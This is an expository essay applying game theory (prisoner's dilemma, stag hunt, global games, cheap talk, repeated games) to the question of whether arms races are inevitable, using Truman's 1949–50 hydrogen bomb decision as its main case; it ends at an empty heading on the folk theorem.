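# When Believing a Race Is Inevitable Makes It So: Expectation, Defection and Stable Cooperation under Collective Risk

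## The claim that a race is inevitable, and the games used to test it

People who share a danger can often reduce it if they all hold back from, for example, building a weapon, emptying a fishery, or releasing a technology before anyone understands it. A common objection is that others will press ahead anyway, so restraint hurts those who practise it and protects nobody. Governments have argued this about weapons, and executives of AI companies about slowing down their own work. The objection is sometimes correct. In other cases, each side races only because it expects the other to, so the expectation itself causes the race. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to tell these cases apart.

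### The hydrogen bomb decision

In September 1949 President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. For the next four months a small circle of American officials and scientists argued in secret about whether to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which they expected to be hundreds of times as powerful as their existing bombs. On 31 January 1950 three advisers brought Truman their recommendation in a meeting that reportedly lasted seven minutes. He reportedly asked, "Can the Russians do it?", and when everyone nodded he replied that in that case "we have no choice". McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, told the story in The New York Review of Books in 1982, relying on an aide who had probably heard it from Secretary of State Dean Acheson. A history on Oxford University Press's blog gives the same length for the meeting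 but has Truman asking instead what the hell they were waiting for.

The reasoning was already on paper. In a memorandum of 23 November the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States to lack it. They added that a unilateral American decision to abstain "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere". Put in general terms, this is the inevitability argument:

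1. The others will race whatever we do.
2. If they race, we do better by racing.
3. So we should race.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the way people come to accept those premises is a problem. Truman asked whether the Russians *could* build the bomb, and the answer was a nod. That does little to establish the much stronger claim his conclusion needed, that they *would* build it even if the United States did not.

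The claim that others will race "whatever we do" is therefore a claim about what they would do if we held back. That may depend on how we hold back. A government can quietly stop work, renounce the weapon publicly and for good, or offer to stay out for as long as its rival does. The Joint Chiefs considered a unilateral decision, and Acheson could not see why an American renunciation would lead Stalin to do the same. Nobody seriously examined a conditional offer, although the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi had proposed one in writing. They wanted the United States to invite all nations to pledge not to develop the weapon, and they thought instruments could probably detect any test that broke the pledge. According to Bundy, nobody presented this alternative to Truman, and neither government ever raised the matter with the other. The American government had reached a view on how Stalin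 would respond to unilateral restraint, and acted as if it also knew how he would respond to a conditional offer.

### The pragmatist and the idealist

Two attitudes run through this debate and most others like it. The pragmatist takes the others' expected behaviour as given and replies to it. The idealist restrains himself in order to make restraint the rule. (Neither word refers here to a school of philosophy.)

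In *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, a letter printed in the official record, Senator Brien McMahon agreed with his opponents that arms races lead to war, that the Super threatened American cities most of all, and that Western civilisation might collapse whoever won. But he thought catastrophe almost certain if the Russians got the weapon first, and saw a chance of avoiding it if the Americans did. He distrusted reassuring estimates because American and British intelligence had misjudged the date of the first Soviet bomb by three years. He called a promise without inspection "a mere paper pledge", and saw little use in learning that a rival was close to success if one was by then too far behind to catch up.

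The pragmatist can hold this view without liking the race. McMahon urged Truman to go to the United Nations and press for enforceable control of all atomic weapons, but he opposed renouncing the Super before such control existed. The best argument for the pragmatist is that he is responsible for people who will suffer if a hopeful guess about the rival turns out wrong.

The idealists sat on the General Advisory Committee (1949), the panel of scientists, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, that advised the Atomic Energy Commission. Six of them recommended an unqualified commitment never to build the Super, and saw in it a chance of "providing by example some limitations on the totality of war". Their position is stronger than the word "example" suggests, because each side predicts what the other will do partly from what it sees the other doing. A government that arms because it expects its rival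 to arm gives the rival a reason to arm. If all governments treat each other's conduct as fixed, it stays fixed, even when they would all like to change it. To change it, one of them must first give the others evidence that it will act differently.

The six had no grounds for thinking that Stalin would respond to it. Bundy, who thought a great opportunity for arms control may have been missed, found that neither Oppenheimer nor his colleague James Conant ever gave solid reasons for this hope. Fermi and Rabi, the committee's minority, had the sounder proposal because it did not rest on that hope alone. Like the idealist, they wanted restraint as the rule, but they made the American commitment depend on the Soviet reply. Bundy concluded, in what seems a fair judgment of both sides, that Truman chose rightly on the issue as his advisers presented it, but that they had presented it too simply.

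### Four games

Whether the inevitability argument succeeds depends on what the players want, and game theorists have a compact notation for this. Take two players, each of whom either cooperates or defects. To cooperate is to restrain oneself as all would wish; to defect is to press ahead for one's own advantage or safety. A player can then end up with one of four payoffs:

- T (for "temptation"), from defecting while the other cooperates;
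- R ("reward"), from joint cooperation;
- P ("punishment"), from joint defection;
- S ("sucker's payoff"), from cooperating while the other defects.

A player's best reply is the action with the highest payoff for him, given what the others do or what he expects them to do. In an equilibrium, every player's choice is a best reply to the others' choices, so no player gains by changing only his own. Players may all dislike an equilibrium and still have no reason to change their choices individually.

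The order in which the players rank the four payoffs determines the game. The table leaves out equilibria in which players choose at random.

| Game | Ranking | Best reply to cooperation | Best reply to defection | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Defect | Defect | Both defect |
| Assurance game | R > T > P > S | Cooperate | Defect | Both cooperate; both defect |
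| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Defect | Cooperate | One defects, the other cooperates |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Defect | Defect | Both defect |

**Prisoner's dilemma.** Two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each earns more by undercutting, whatever the other charges, but once both have cut their prices they share the same customers at a thinner margin. If the players meet only once, the conclusion of the inevitability argument is correct here, but it doesn't depend on the forecast, because a player who was certain that his rival would hold back would still defect.

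The **assurance game** is also called the stag hunt, after a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Hunters can take a deer only if each keeps to his post. If a hare ran past one of them, Rousseau had no doubt that he would chase it "without scruple", because people in that early state of society did not think about the future. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) pointed out in *The Stag Hunt* that the story does not specify what a hare is worth or how likely the hunt is to succeed. In *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, Skyrms (2003) added that nobody can take a deer alone, that the chance of catching a hare does not depend on the others, and that a deer is worth much more. (Strictly, the second assumption makes T equal to P. In a race it is natural to put T a little higher, since it is easier to race against a rival who holds back than against one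 who also races.) Under these assumptions, a hunter leaves his post only because he doubts that the others will stay at theirs, not because he is greedy or short-sighted.

*Evolution and the Social Contract* (Skyrms, 2009) makes the same point with a rowing boat. Two men sit side by side with one oar each, and if only one rows, the boat turns in circles. Each wants to row if the other rows, and to save his strength if the other does not.

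In this game we do better by racing if they race, so our best choice depends on whether they will. A rival with assurance payoffs who sees us hold back, and trusts what he sees, does best by holding back too, whereas a rival with prisoner's dilemma payoffs does best by racing and taking advantage of us. So the claim that the others will race whatever we do is largely a claim about how they rank R and T and what they can see.

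**Chicken.** Two drivers meet head-on in a lane with room for one car. Each would like the other to pull onto the verge, and the worst result for both is that neither does. The second premise is false in this game, because a driver who knows the other will not stop does better to pull over. It is therefore a mistake to reason that "they are coming anyway, so we must keep going". Each driver also gains by convincing the other that he cannot stop, so a side's public declaration that it will never slow down may be a tactic, and is poor evidence of what it would do.

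**Deadlock.** Two neighbours consider leaving their cars at home on Sundays to keep the street quiet, but both like driving and neither minds the noise. Each would most like to be the only one driving, but would still rather they both drove than neither did. A race between such players really is inevitable, and neither has reason to regret it, though other people on the street may.

It is often hard to tell which game people are in, and much of the quarrel in 1949 was about this. The six scientists who formed the majority of the General Advisory Committee held that the existing stock of atomic bombs could answer a Soviet Super about as well as another Super could, which amounts to ranking S above P. McMahon replied that matching one Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles would take about 143 ordinary atomic bombs, which puts P well above S. The majority also thought that the weapon would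 damage American interests through its effect on world opinion, even if the Soviets had no Super. Read literally, this ranks R above T as well, and the two rankings together make holding back the better choice whatever the other side does. Skyrms calls that game "Prisoner's Delight". On the majority's own account of the payoffs, the case for holding back did not depend on Stalin doing the same.

Deadlock looks less likely, at least from what the Americans said. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman promised to continue the work only until "a satisfactory plan for international control" existed, so he claimed to prefer joint control to the race. Leaders have good reason to say this whether or not they mean it. Even if Truman meant it, the statement doesn't show whether he would have preferred joint control to being the only one with the bomb. His preferences would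 fit an assurance game if he did, and a prisoner's dilemma if he didn't.

### Two sets of payoffs

The ranking is enough to find the equilibria in the table. The sizes of the payoffs start to matter once a player is unsure what the other will do, so it helps to fix some numbers:

| | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Assurance game | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a player facing a cooperator gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, while a player facing a defector gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated. With the assurance payoffs, a player facing a cooperator gets 4 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, while a player facing a defector gets 0 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. The players can settle on both cooperating,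 for 4 each, or both defecting, for 2 each, because in either case neither gains by switching alone.

The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game if players expect a large enough penalty for defecting against a cooperator. With an expected penalty worth 3, for example, T falls from 5 to 2, which is below R.

### When a belief makes itself true

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert K. Merton named the idea and gave its best-known illustration. The fictional Last National Bank is flourishing in 1932 when a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and the queue alarms other depositors. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the bank fails within two days. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the false idea come true. He added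 that the prophet will then cite events as proof that he was right all along.

Merton gives an arms race as one of his shorter examples. Two nations believe that war between them is "inevitable", so each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones. Their stockpiles grow, and the anticipation of war helps to bring it about.

Merton's word "false" fits such cases poorly, because if the rival has not yet decided whether to race, the belief that he will is neither clearly true nor clearly false. Michael Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, avoids this problem by describing self-fulfilling beliefs as "false or arbitrary" and asking what would have happened if people had believed something else. In his example, police attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. Although nobody can say whether the crowd was peaceful by nature, one can ask whether it would have dispersed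 if the police had shown restraint. A self-fulfilling belief is therefore one that causes the behaviour that makes it true, and a different belief would have led to a different outcome.

For a belief to count as self-fulfilling, Biggs also requires that some of those involved mistake the cause and think their belief merely reflected the facts. This requirement is best dropped for races, because rivals in an assurance game may fully understand that only mutual suspicion keeps them racing and still be unable to stop.

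A belief is self-fulfilling only if the outcome would have been different without it. Some beliefs fail this test because they would be true anyway. Merton contrasts the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit is unaffected by predictions, and a bank that has already lost its depositors' money will fail however calm they are. The expectation that a rival will defect in a single prisoner's dilemma is also of this kind, because he would defect whatever either player believed. Other beliefs are false but harmless, as when one nervous depositor withdraws his savings and the bank survives. False beliefs can also have enormous consequences without making themselves true. Bundy notes that Franklin Roosevelt launched the American atomic bomb programme out of fear of a German effort that did not exist. That fear led to an American bomb, but it did not cause Germany to build one.

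In the assurance game, the belief can be fully self-fulfilling. Two players who expect defection both defect and get 2 each, so their forecasts come true. If both had expected cooperation, they would have cooperated and got 4 each. But neither can escape just by coming to trust the other, because a player who cooperates alone gets 0, and the other player can't see that he has changed his mind. Merton similarly argued that the cycle of prejudice ends when people abandon the original belief, but that they can't do this by a simple act of will.

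The little evidence Bundy had from the Soviet side suggested that the American belief of 1949 was not self-fulfilling. He found no sign of Soviet hesitation, and thought the Soviet decision might have come before the American one. The Joint Chiefs were probably right that the Soviet Union would have gone ahead if the United States had shown silent or unilateral restraint. Nobody knows what would have happened if the United States had made a conditional offer, and Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have accepted one. A test ban could have prevented the weapon's development only if it had come before the first test, and the United States carried out the first multimegaton explosion on 1 November 1952.

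## How expecting defection makes defection rational

### The belief threshold

A player in the assurance game wants to do whatever the other does, but he usually has to choose before he knows what that is. How confident he needs to be depends on the payoffs. Let p be the probability, in his own estimate, that the other will cooperate. On average, cooperating then gives him pR + (1 − p)S, and defecting gives him pT + (1 − p)P. Cooperating pays at least as well if

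p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S).

The left side is what he gains by cooperating with a cooperator, multiplied by the chance of meeting one. The right side is what he loses by cooperating with a defector, multiplied by the chance of that. Solving for p gives his belief threshold, the lowest probability of the other's cooperation at which his own cooperation pays:

p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

With the assurance payoffs used earlier (T = 3, R = 4, P = 2, S = 0), cooperating yields 1 more than defecting against a cooperator and 2 less against a defector, so the threshold for cooperating is a 2/3 chance that the other player cooperates. A player who puts that chance at 60% can expect 2.4 from cooperating (0.6 × 4) and 2.6 from defecting (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2), so he defects. If the other player makes the same estimate, he defects too, and they get 2 each. Both would have preferred to cooperate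 for 4 each, and both thought the other would probably cooperate.

A race can therefore start from a much weaker belief than the first premise of the inevitability argument, that the others will race whatever we do. With these payoffs, racing is rational once a side puts the chance that its rival will race slightly above one in three. Doubts of that size are hard to dispel even with good intelligence about the rival. Once both sides have raced, each has evidence for a much worse view of the other than it held at the start.

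Things get worse if each player knows the other's estimate. Two players who both say "60%" can each work out that the other will defect, so the estimate falls to zero. If both say "70%", each can work out that the other will cooperate, and the estimate rises to certainty. (At exactly 2/3 there is a third equilibrium, in which both choose at random and cooperate two times in three, but the slightest change in either player's belief upsets it.)

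Changing the payoffs can also get a doubtful player to cooperate, even if his opinion of his rival stays the same. If a lone cooperator is partly protected, so that S rises from 0 to 1, the threshold falls to 1/2 and the player with the 60% estimate cooperates. Lowering T from 3 to 2 has the same effect. A warning that racing is terrible may achieve less than people hope, because the threshold doesn't change if the warning lowers P and S by the same amount.

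In a single prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best reply whatever a player believes the rival will do. With the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. If p is the probability that the rival cooperates, the average gain from defecting is 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, which is always positive and is largest when the player is certain the rival will cooperate. Beliefs do matter when the same players meet repeatedly. They also matter when an expected penalty of 3 for defecting against a cooperator turns the game into an assurance game, because the penalty deters only players who believe p is at least 1/2.

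In chicken the inequality turns round, and pessimism produces restraint.

### Risk dominance

Players who meet for the first time may have no evidence about each other. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a test for such cases in their 1988 book on choosing between equilibria. An equilibrium action is risk-dominant if it has the higher expected payoff when the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect. With the assurance payoffs, cooperating then brings 2 on average and defecting 2.5, so defecting is risk-dominant, even though both players do better if both cooperate. In a symmetric two-player game, defecting is risk-dominant exactly when the belief threshold is above one half.

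Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, explain why Harsanyi and Selten thought even odds deserved this role. Their explanation uses an outside observer who knows the payoffs but not how confident each player is that the other will cooperate. To him, every level of confidence from 0 to 100% is equally likely. A player cooperates only if his confidence is above 2/3, so the observer puts the chance that he cooperates at 1/3. If the players adopt this forecast, both defect, because 1/3 is below the 2/3 threshold. If the threshold were 1/3, the observer would forecast cooperation with probability 2/3, and both players would cooperate.

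The same paper gives an example in which the worse equilibrium looks sensible. Someone offers you a bet that wins $10,000 if another person, whom you cannot contact, accepts a similar bet, and loses $90,000 if that person declines. If you decline, you lose nothing. You both gain if you both accept, but the belief threshold is 90%, so accepting has a positive expected value only if you think the other person is more than 90% likely to accept. Van Damme and Carlsson think many people would hesitate even if the two could talk beforehand.

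Harsanyi and Selten's theory used risk dominance, but where one equilibrium was better for everybody, it selected that one even if the other was safer. A common defence is that players would persuade each other to choose the better equilibrium if they could talk, and since they know this, they can reach it without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson reply that this argument comes close to assuming that the group is rational, when the task was to derive the group's behaviour from its members' reasoning. In 1995, Harsanyi changed his view and favoured risk dominance.

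The reply is a good one, but risk dominance treats ignorance of what a rival will do as a fifty-fifty belief, and rivals who have dealt with each other for years are rarely that uncertain. Two firms that have tacitly cooperated for a decade may each be 95% sure that the other will continue, and then it doesn't matter that defecting would be the better bet between strangers. If racing is the risk-dominant action, rivals without a history have reason to fear a race, but they don't yet have proof that one is coming.

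### More than two players

In a larger group, each member's choice depends on how many others he expects to cooperate. The economist Amartya Sen described this in 1967 as the problem of assurance, in which each member is willing to do his part if he can count on the rest to do theirs.

In Van Damme and Carlsson's stag hunt, any number of players choose between a safe action, which pays a fixed amount, and a risky one, which pays more the more players choose it. Everyone choosing the risky action is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing the safe one. If players generally expect few others to cooperate by choosing the risky action, they all choose the safe one and end up in the worse equilibrium.

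Suppose that ten countries could each develop a dangerous technology. A country that goes ahead gets 2. A country that holds back gets 4 if at least seven of the ten hold back, and 0 otherwise. Economists often call a number like seven a "critical mass", a term from physics that Thomas Schelling did much to popularize. For holding back to be worthwhile, a country needs at least an even chance that at least six of the other nine will hold back too. If it treats their decisions as independent, it has to give each of them about a 61% chance of doing so. A country therefore wants to hold back if it expects at least six others to do the same, and to go ahead if it expects fewer.

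If all ten countries must hold back for restraint to be worth anything, a country that is 90% sure of each of the others can be only 39% sure that all nine will hold back (0.9 to the power 9), so it goes ahead. It would need to be about 93% sure of each to hold back itself. Van Damme and Carlsson give a general version, in which each hunter has a small chance ε of coming across a hare too good to pass up. Cooperation among n hunters can survive only if (1 − ε) to the power n − 1 is at least as large as the safe payoff divided by the payoff from a successful hunt. With a ratio of one half, as in the example, and a 5% chance of a hare, cooperation can survive among at most fourteen hunters.

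People who call a race inevitable often argue that somebody will always defect. The strength of this argument depends on how much damage a single defector can do. If one defector ruins everything, the argument is strong, and it gets stronger as the number of players grows. If only seven of ten countries need to cooperate, it fails, because three can defect without giving the other seven a reason to follow.

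The payoffs in the example favour restraint in that a country that goes ahead gets 2 whether or not the others hold back. If it got 5 when seven others held back, it would rather be one of the three going ahead than one of the seven holding back, and confidence in the others would become a reason to defect.

### Fear of the other's fear

So far the players' doubts have had a fixed size. But a player can also be unsure what the other thinks of him. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether, even between two rational players who fully understood their predicament, a small initial chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect as each came to fear the other's fear.

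Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, quote Schelling's best-known illustration. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun, and finds an armed burglar. Both men would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but a fight may start anyway. The burglar may think that the householder wants to shoot, and so shoot first. He may also think that the householder expects him to shoot and therefore has a reason to shoot first, and so on.

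An unreliable warning system can also cause this fear. Schelling's *The strategy of conflict* (1960) considers a system that can mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or an attacking plane for a seagull. On a fixed budget, making one error rarer generally makes the other more common. A country whose rival has a system prone to false alarms has to worry about being attacked by mistake, which gives it a reason to act early.

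Schelling looked for the remedy in the payoffs. Econlib's *Thomas Schelling*, a short biography, cites his comparison with a duel. If both duellists were sure of living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain much by firing first, and neither would have much reason to expect the other to do so. He concluded that measures against surprise attack should protect weapons first, even before people. Protecting weapons raises S, the payoff of the side that waits while the other strikes. If S in the running example rises from 0 to 1.5, the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/3, so each side can tolerate much more doubt about its rival even though the rival is no friendlier.

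A small doubt doesn't always grow. Suppose two players both have a threshold of 2/3, and each has a 5% chance of being a fanatic who defects whatever happens. An ordinary player is then 95% sure of meeting another ordinary player, far above 2/3, so ordinary players can keep cooperating. Baliga and Sjöström make this point about an earlier model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, which had only "greedy" states and "security seekers". If the greedy states are rare enough, the security seekers have no reason to arm. Fear can spread only if there are also players in between, who are frightened by the fanatics and frighten others in turn.

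### Global games

The economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme found one way this can happen, and Morris and Shin (2000) work through their example in *Global Games*. Two people consider a joint venture. Staying out pays 0. Going in pays θ if the other person also goes in and θ − 1 if not, so θ measures how good the venture is. If θ is above 1, going in is better whatever the other person does. If θ is below 0, staying out is better whatever the other person does. If θ is between 0 and 1, the venture is an assurance game with a belief threshold of 1 − θ.

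Now let each player see θ with a small error that the other cannot observe. The argument then goes up from the bottom:

1. A player whose reading is below 0 stays out.
2. A player whose reading is just above 0 knows that the other's reading is about as likely to be lower as higher. There is thus nearly an even chance that the other has a reading below 0 and stays out. Going in would bring him about −1/2 on average, so he stays out too.
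3. A player with a slightly higher reading can work this out. He knows that people just below him will stay out, and he has about an even chance of facing one of them, so he also stays out.
4. This continues until the venture is good enough to be worth joining with only an even chance of a partner, which happens at a reading of 1/2.

The same argument works starting from high readings. Players with readings above 1 go in, which reassures those with slightly lower readings, so they go in too, and this continues down to 1/2. The only strategy left is to go in above 1/2 and stay out below it. If the true θ is 0.4, both players stay out, even though they may know θ to within a hundredth and know that each would gain about 0.4 if both went in.

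The cutoff does not depend on the size of the error. It arises because neither player can be quite sure what the other has seen, or what the other thinks he has seen. This uncertainty means that the remote possibility that the venture is worthless affects even players who are certain that it is good. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) proves that, in general, for games with two players and two actions, this kind of reasoning forces the players into the risk-dominant equilibrium as the error approaches zero.

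For two players, this gives risk dominance a firmer basis than Harsanyi and Selten's observer. In larger groups, the two approaches differ. Van Damme and Carlsson's stag hunt paper shows that a player who is slightly uncertain about the payoffs should act as if every possible number of cooperators among the others were equally likely. In the ten-country example, that number runs from zero to nine, and restraint succeeds in the four of those ten cases where at least six others hold back. Holding back is then worth 1.6 on average, less than the 2 from going ahead. If five countries were enough instead of seven, holding back would be worth 2.4, and all ten would do it.

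People may not reason through so many steps, and Van Damme and Carlsson admit that they credit their hunters with far more rationality than Rousseau did. Morris and Shin's partial answer is that a player who treats every level of cooperation as equally likely, and chooses accordingly, will make the same choice without going through the steps.

Global games also complicate the idea of a self-fulfilling belief. Morris and Shin argue that a model has several equilibria, each sustained by its own belief, largely because it makes simplifying assumptions. It assumes that everybody knows the payoffs, knows that everybody else knows them, and is certain how the others will act. Without those assumptions, the payoffs determine which belief prevails. The two people who stay out of a venture worth 0.4 are right to be pessimistic, in the sense that they could not reasonably have believed anything else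 given what each of them could see. But mutual doubt still causes the harm, because if they could both see θ together, going in would be an equilibrium again.

Everyone who hears a public statement knows that the others have heard it too. Morris and Shin use this to explain why markets seem to overreact when a central banker states the obvious. Similarly, an official who publicly announces that a race is inevitable may give his rivals no new facts, but he tells each of them what the others now have reason to expect.

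### A private cost of arming

In a global game, both players try to measure the same thing. But rival governments are often uncertain about how reluctant the other side is to arm. That can depend on its finances, its voters and its leader's conscience, and one government's reluctance may reveal nothing about the other's. Baliga and Sjöström built their model for this case.

Two countries decide at the same moment whether to acquire a new weapon. If neither does, both get 0. A country that arms pays a cost c, known only to itself, and gains μ (mu) if the other is unarmed. A country that stays unarmed while the other arms loses d. If q is the probability that the rival arms, arming pays when

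c ≤ (1 − q)μ + qd.

Suppose a country gains 1 from arming alone and loses 11 from being unarmed against an armed rival, and countries' costs of arming are spread evenly from 0 to 10. A country then arms if c ≤ 1 + 10q, where c is its cost and q is the probability that its rival arms. Countries with a cost below 1 arm whatever they expect, and they make up 10% of the possible rivals. Every country knows this, so q is at least 10%, and countries with costs up to 2 arm as well. That raises q to 20%, so countries with costs up to 3 also arm. Each round of this reasoning adds another tenth of the countries, and after ten rounds every country arms.

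A country whose cost of arming is 10 would stay unarmed if it thought there was even a 10% chance that its rival would too. It arms because it thinks the chance is lower. In 81% of pairings, neither country has a cost below 1, so both would prefer that neither armed. Both arm anyway, and each ends up worse off by the full cost of its weapons.

Fewer than one aggressive rival in ten can start the chain. If the gain from arming alone is 0.01 instead of 1, only one possible rival in a thousand arms regardless. The chain then takes 49 rounds, but it still reaches everybody. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this happens for any positive gain, however small, if the distribution of costs meets what they call the multiplier condition. This requires F(c) × d to be at least c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of possible rivals with a cost below c. Whatever a country's cost, rivals with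 lower costs must be common enough that fear of them alone makes it arm.

The chain stops under other distributions of costs. If costs run evenly from 0 to 20, only 5% of countries have a cost below 1. When they arm, countries with costs up to 1.5 arm too, then those with costs up to 1.75, and the steps shrink until the chain stops at a cost of 2, with 10% of countries arming. (This example departs from Baliga and Sjöström's model, which assumes that every country would rather arm than face an armed rival unarmed. Here the countries with costs above 11 would not.) The chain can also stop if costs run from 0 to 10 but bunch towards the top, as when the share of countries with a cost below c is (c/10)². The table compares the three cases, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 11 throughout. Its last two columns give the share of countries that end up arming, depending on what everybody expects at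 the start.

| Distribution of costs | Arm whatever they expect | If all first expect only those to arm | If all first expect everyone to arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, 0 to 10 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Even, 0 to 20 | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Bunched towards the top, 0 to 10 | 1% | About 1.3% | 100% |

The claim that a race is inevitable is true in the first row, where trust collapses whatever level it starts from. It is false in the second row, because even if everyone began by expecting a race, only the 55% with costs up to 11 would arm. The expectation would then fall, and fewer would arm, until it reached 10%. The claim is fully self-fulfilling only in the third row. There, the expectation grows until all countries arm if they expect more than about 79% of their rivals to do so, and dies away if they expect fewer.

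Telling these rows apart in practice would require knowing roughly how many possible rivals have low costs, and how sure each side is of the other's cost. The chain depends on wide uncertainty. If both governments are nearly certain that the other's cost is around 6, few possible rivals have costs in the range through which the fear has to spread, and restraint is an equilibrium again. Making just one government's cost public also helps. In the first row, a country whose cost everyone knows to be above 2 can safely hold back, because the 10% chance of a determined aggressor isn't enough to make it arm. A rival with a cost above 1 can then hold back too.

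The model also assumes that a hostile act makes the other side more hostile. In their later paper, *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) find that this holds when conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, toughness on one side makes the other give way, as in chicken, so the fear does not reinforce itself.

### Whether talk can break the chain

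The two governments could talk before they decide, but no court can enforce their promises. Economists call such statements cheap talk because they are free to make and bind nobody. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that cheap talk is especially weak in a stag hunt. Whatever a government plans to do, it wants the other to hold back, so one that plans to arm will promise restraint as readily as one that doesn't. Baliga and Sjöström partly confirm this by showing that everyone still arms if the countries with low arming costs say "hawk" and all the others say "dove".

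They found another arrangement that works. It divides countries into three groups by their cost of arming:

- **Very tough** countries, with the lowest costs, say "dove" and arm anyway.
- **Fairly tough** countries, with slightly higher costs, say "hawk".
- **Normal** countries, with all higher costs, say "dove" and mean it.

Both governments speak at the same time. If both say "hawk", neither arms. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both arm. If both say "dove", a normal government holds back and a very tough one arms.

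No group gains by changing its message, even though it seems odd that two countries that both say "hawk" make peace. A very tough country wants an unarmed rival, and saying "dove" is the best way to get one. A fairly tough country cares most about not being unarmed when its rival arms. If it says "hawk", it usually ends up arming, but it always learns what its rival will do. A normal country wants to avoid arming, and saying "hawk" would draw it into more races.

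The messages break the chain because they separate out the fairly tough countries, which lie between the very tough and the normal ones. After two "dove" messages, a normal country knows that its rival is either very tough or normal. If very tough countries are rare, trusting the rival is worth the risk.

In the version of the example where the gain from arming alone is 0.01, all countries arm if they can't talk. If they can, Baliga and Sjöström's equations class countries with a cost of arming below about 0.85 as very tough and those with a cost above about 0.96 as normal, which makes roughly 90% of countries normal. Neither side then arms in 82% of pairings, one side arms against an unarmed rival in 15%, and both arm in 3%. If the gain is only 0.0001, neither side arms in about 98% of pairings. With the original gain of 1, the equations have no solution, so this arrangement is not possible.

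The theorem applies only when the temptation to arm alone is small enough, which also makes countries that would arm regardless very rare. It requires both sides to speak and to understand the messages in the same way, and it shows only that a peaceful equilibrium exists. There is always another equilibrium in which both sides ignore the messages, and there can also be one in which the messages carry information but peace follows only about half the time. Talking about intentions does not remove a danger that comes from a faulty warning system, and it achieves nothing if both sides would arm even against an unarmed rival, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

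Even where talk works, it leaves some peaceful countries exposed, like the unarmed side in those 15% of pairings. Baliga and Sjöström show that this is unavoidable in any cheap-talk equilibrium that sometimes prevents a race, because a country set on arming has no reason to admit it. They count Hitler's 1935 naval agreement with Britain, which limited his fleet to 35% of the British one, as a promise made by a country set on arming.

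## How repeated interaction sustains cooperation

In the games so far, the players meet only once, but most rivals meet again. The two petrol stations described earlier set their prices every morning, and if one undercuts the other today, it can expect the other to cut its price tomorrow. That prospect can make cooperation a best reply even in a prisoner's dilemma, with no court to enforce it and players who are as selfish as before.

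### What a defector stands to lose

Suppose two players repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the running example (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), and neither knows which round will be the last. The discount factor, δ (delta), is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives the next round relative to the present one. It includes the chance that there is a next round, so a perfectly patient player who expects a 90% chance of another round has a discount factor of 0.9.

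A player now needs a plan that covers whatever the other might do. Two plans are especially well known:

- **Grim trigger:** cooperate until somebody defects, then defect for ever.
- **Tit for tat:** cooperate in the first round, then do whatever the other player did in the round before.

If the rival follows grim trigger, a player can work out whether to cooperate as follows:

1. If he always cooperates, he gets R in every round. Discounted, this adds up to R + δR + δ²R and so on, or R/(1 − δ).
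2. If he defects, he gets T once. The rival then defects for ever, so he does best to defect as well and gets P in every later round. This adds up to T + δP/(1 − δ).
3. Cooperating pays at least as well if R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the payoffs in the running example, the discount factor must be at least 1/2 to sustain cooperation. Defecting gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round. At a discount factor of 1/2, all the later rounds together count as much as the present one, so the gain and the loss are equal. At 0.9, the later rounds count nine times as much, so the defector loses 18 to gain 2. The calculation is the same in every round, so a player who has no reason to defect in the first round won't have one later.

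Tit for tat punishes defection more mildly than grim trigger, so players must be more patient for it to deter them. A player who defects once against it, then cooperates again, gets 5 and 0 over two rounds instead of 3 and 3. Defecting this way gives a higher discounted total unless the discount factor is at least 2/3, so a factor of 0.6 is enough for grim trigger to deter defection but not for tit for tat.

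Tit-for-tat's threat is also less believable than grim trigger's. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns punishing each other and average a payoff of about 2.5 a round, so a patient victim would rather not punish the defection. Grim trigger doesn't have this problem, because once both players expect permanent defection, each wants to defect.

### The folk theorem

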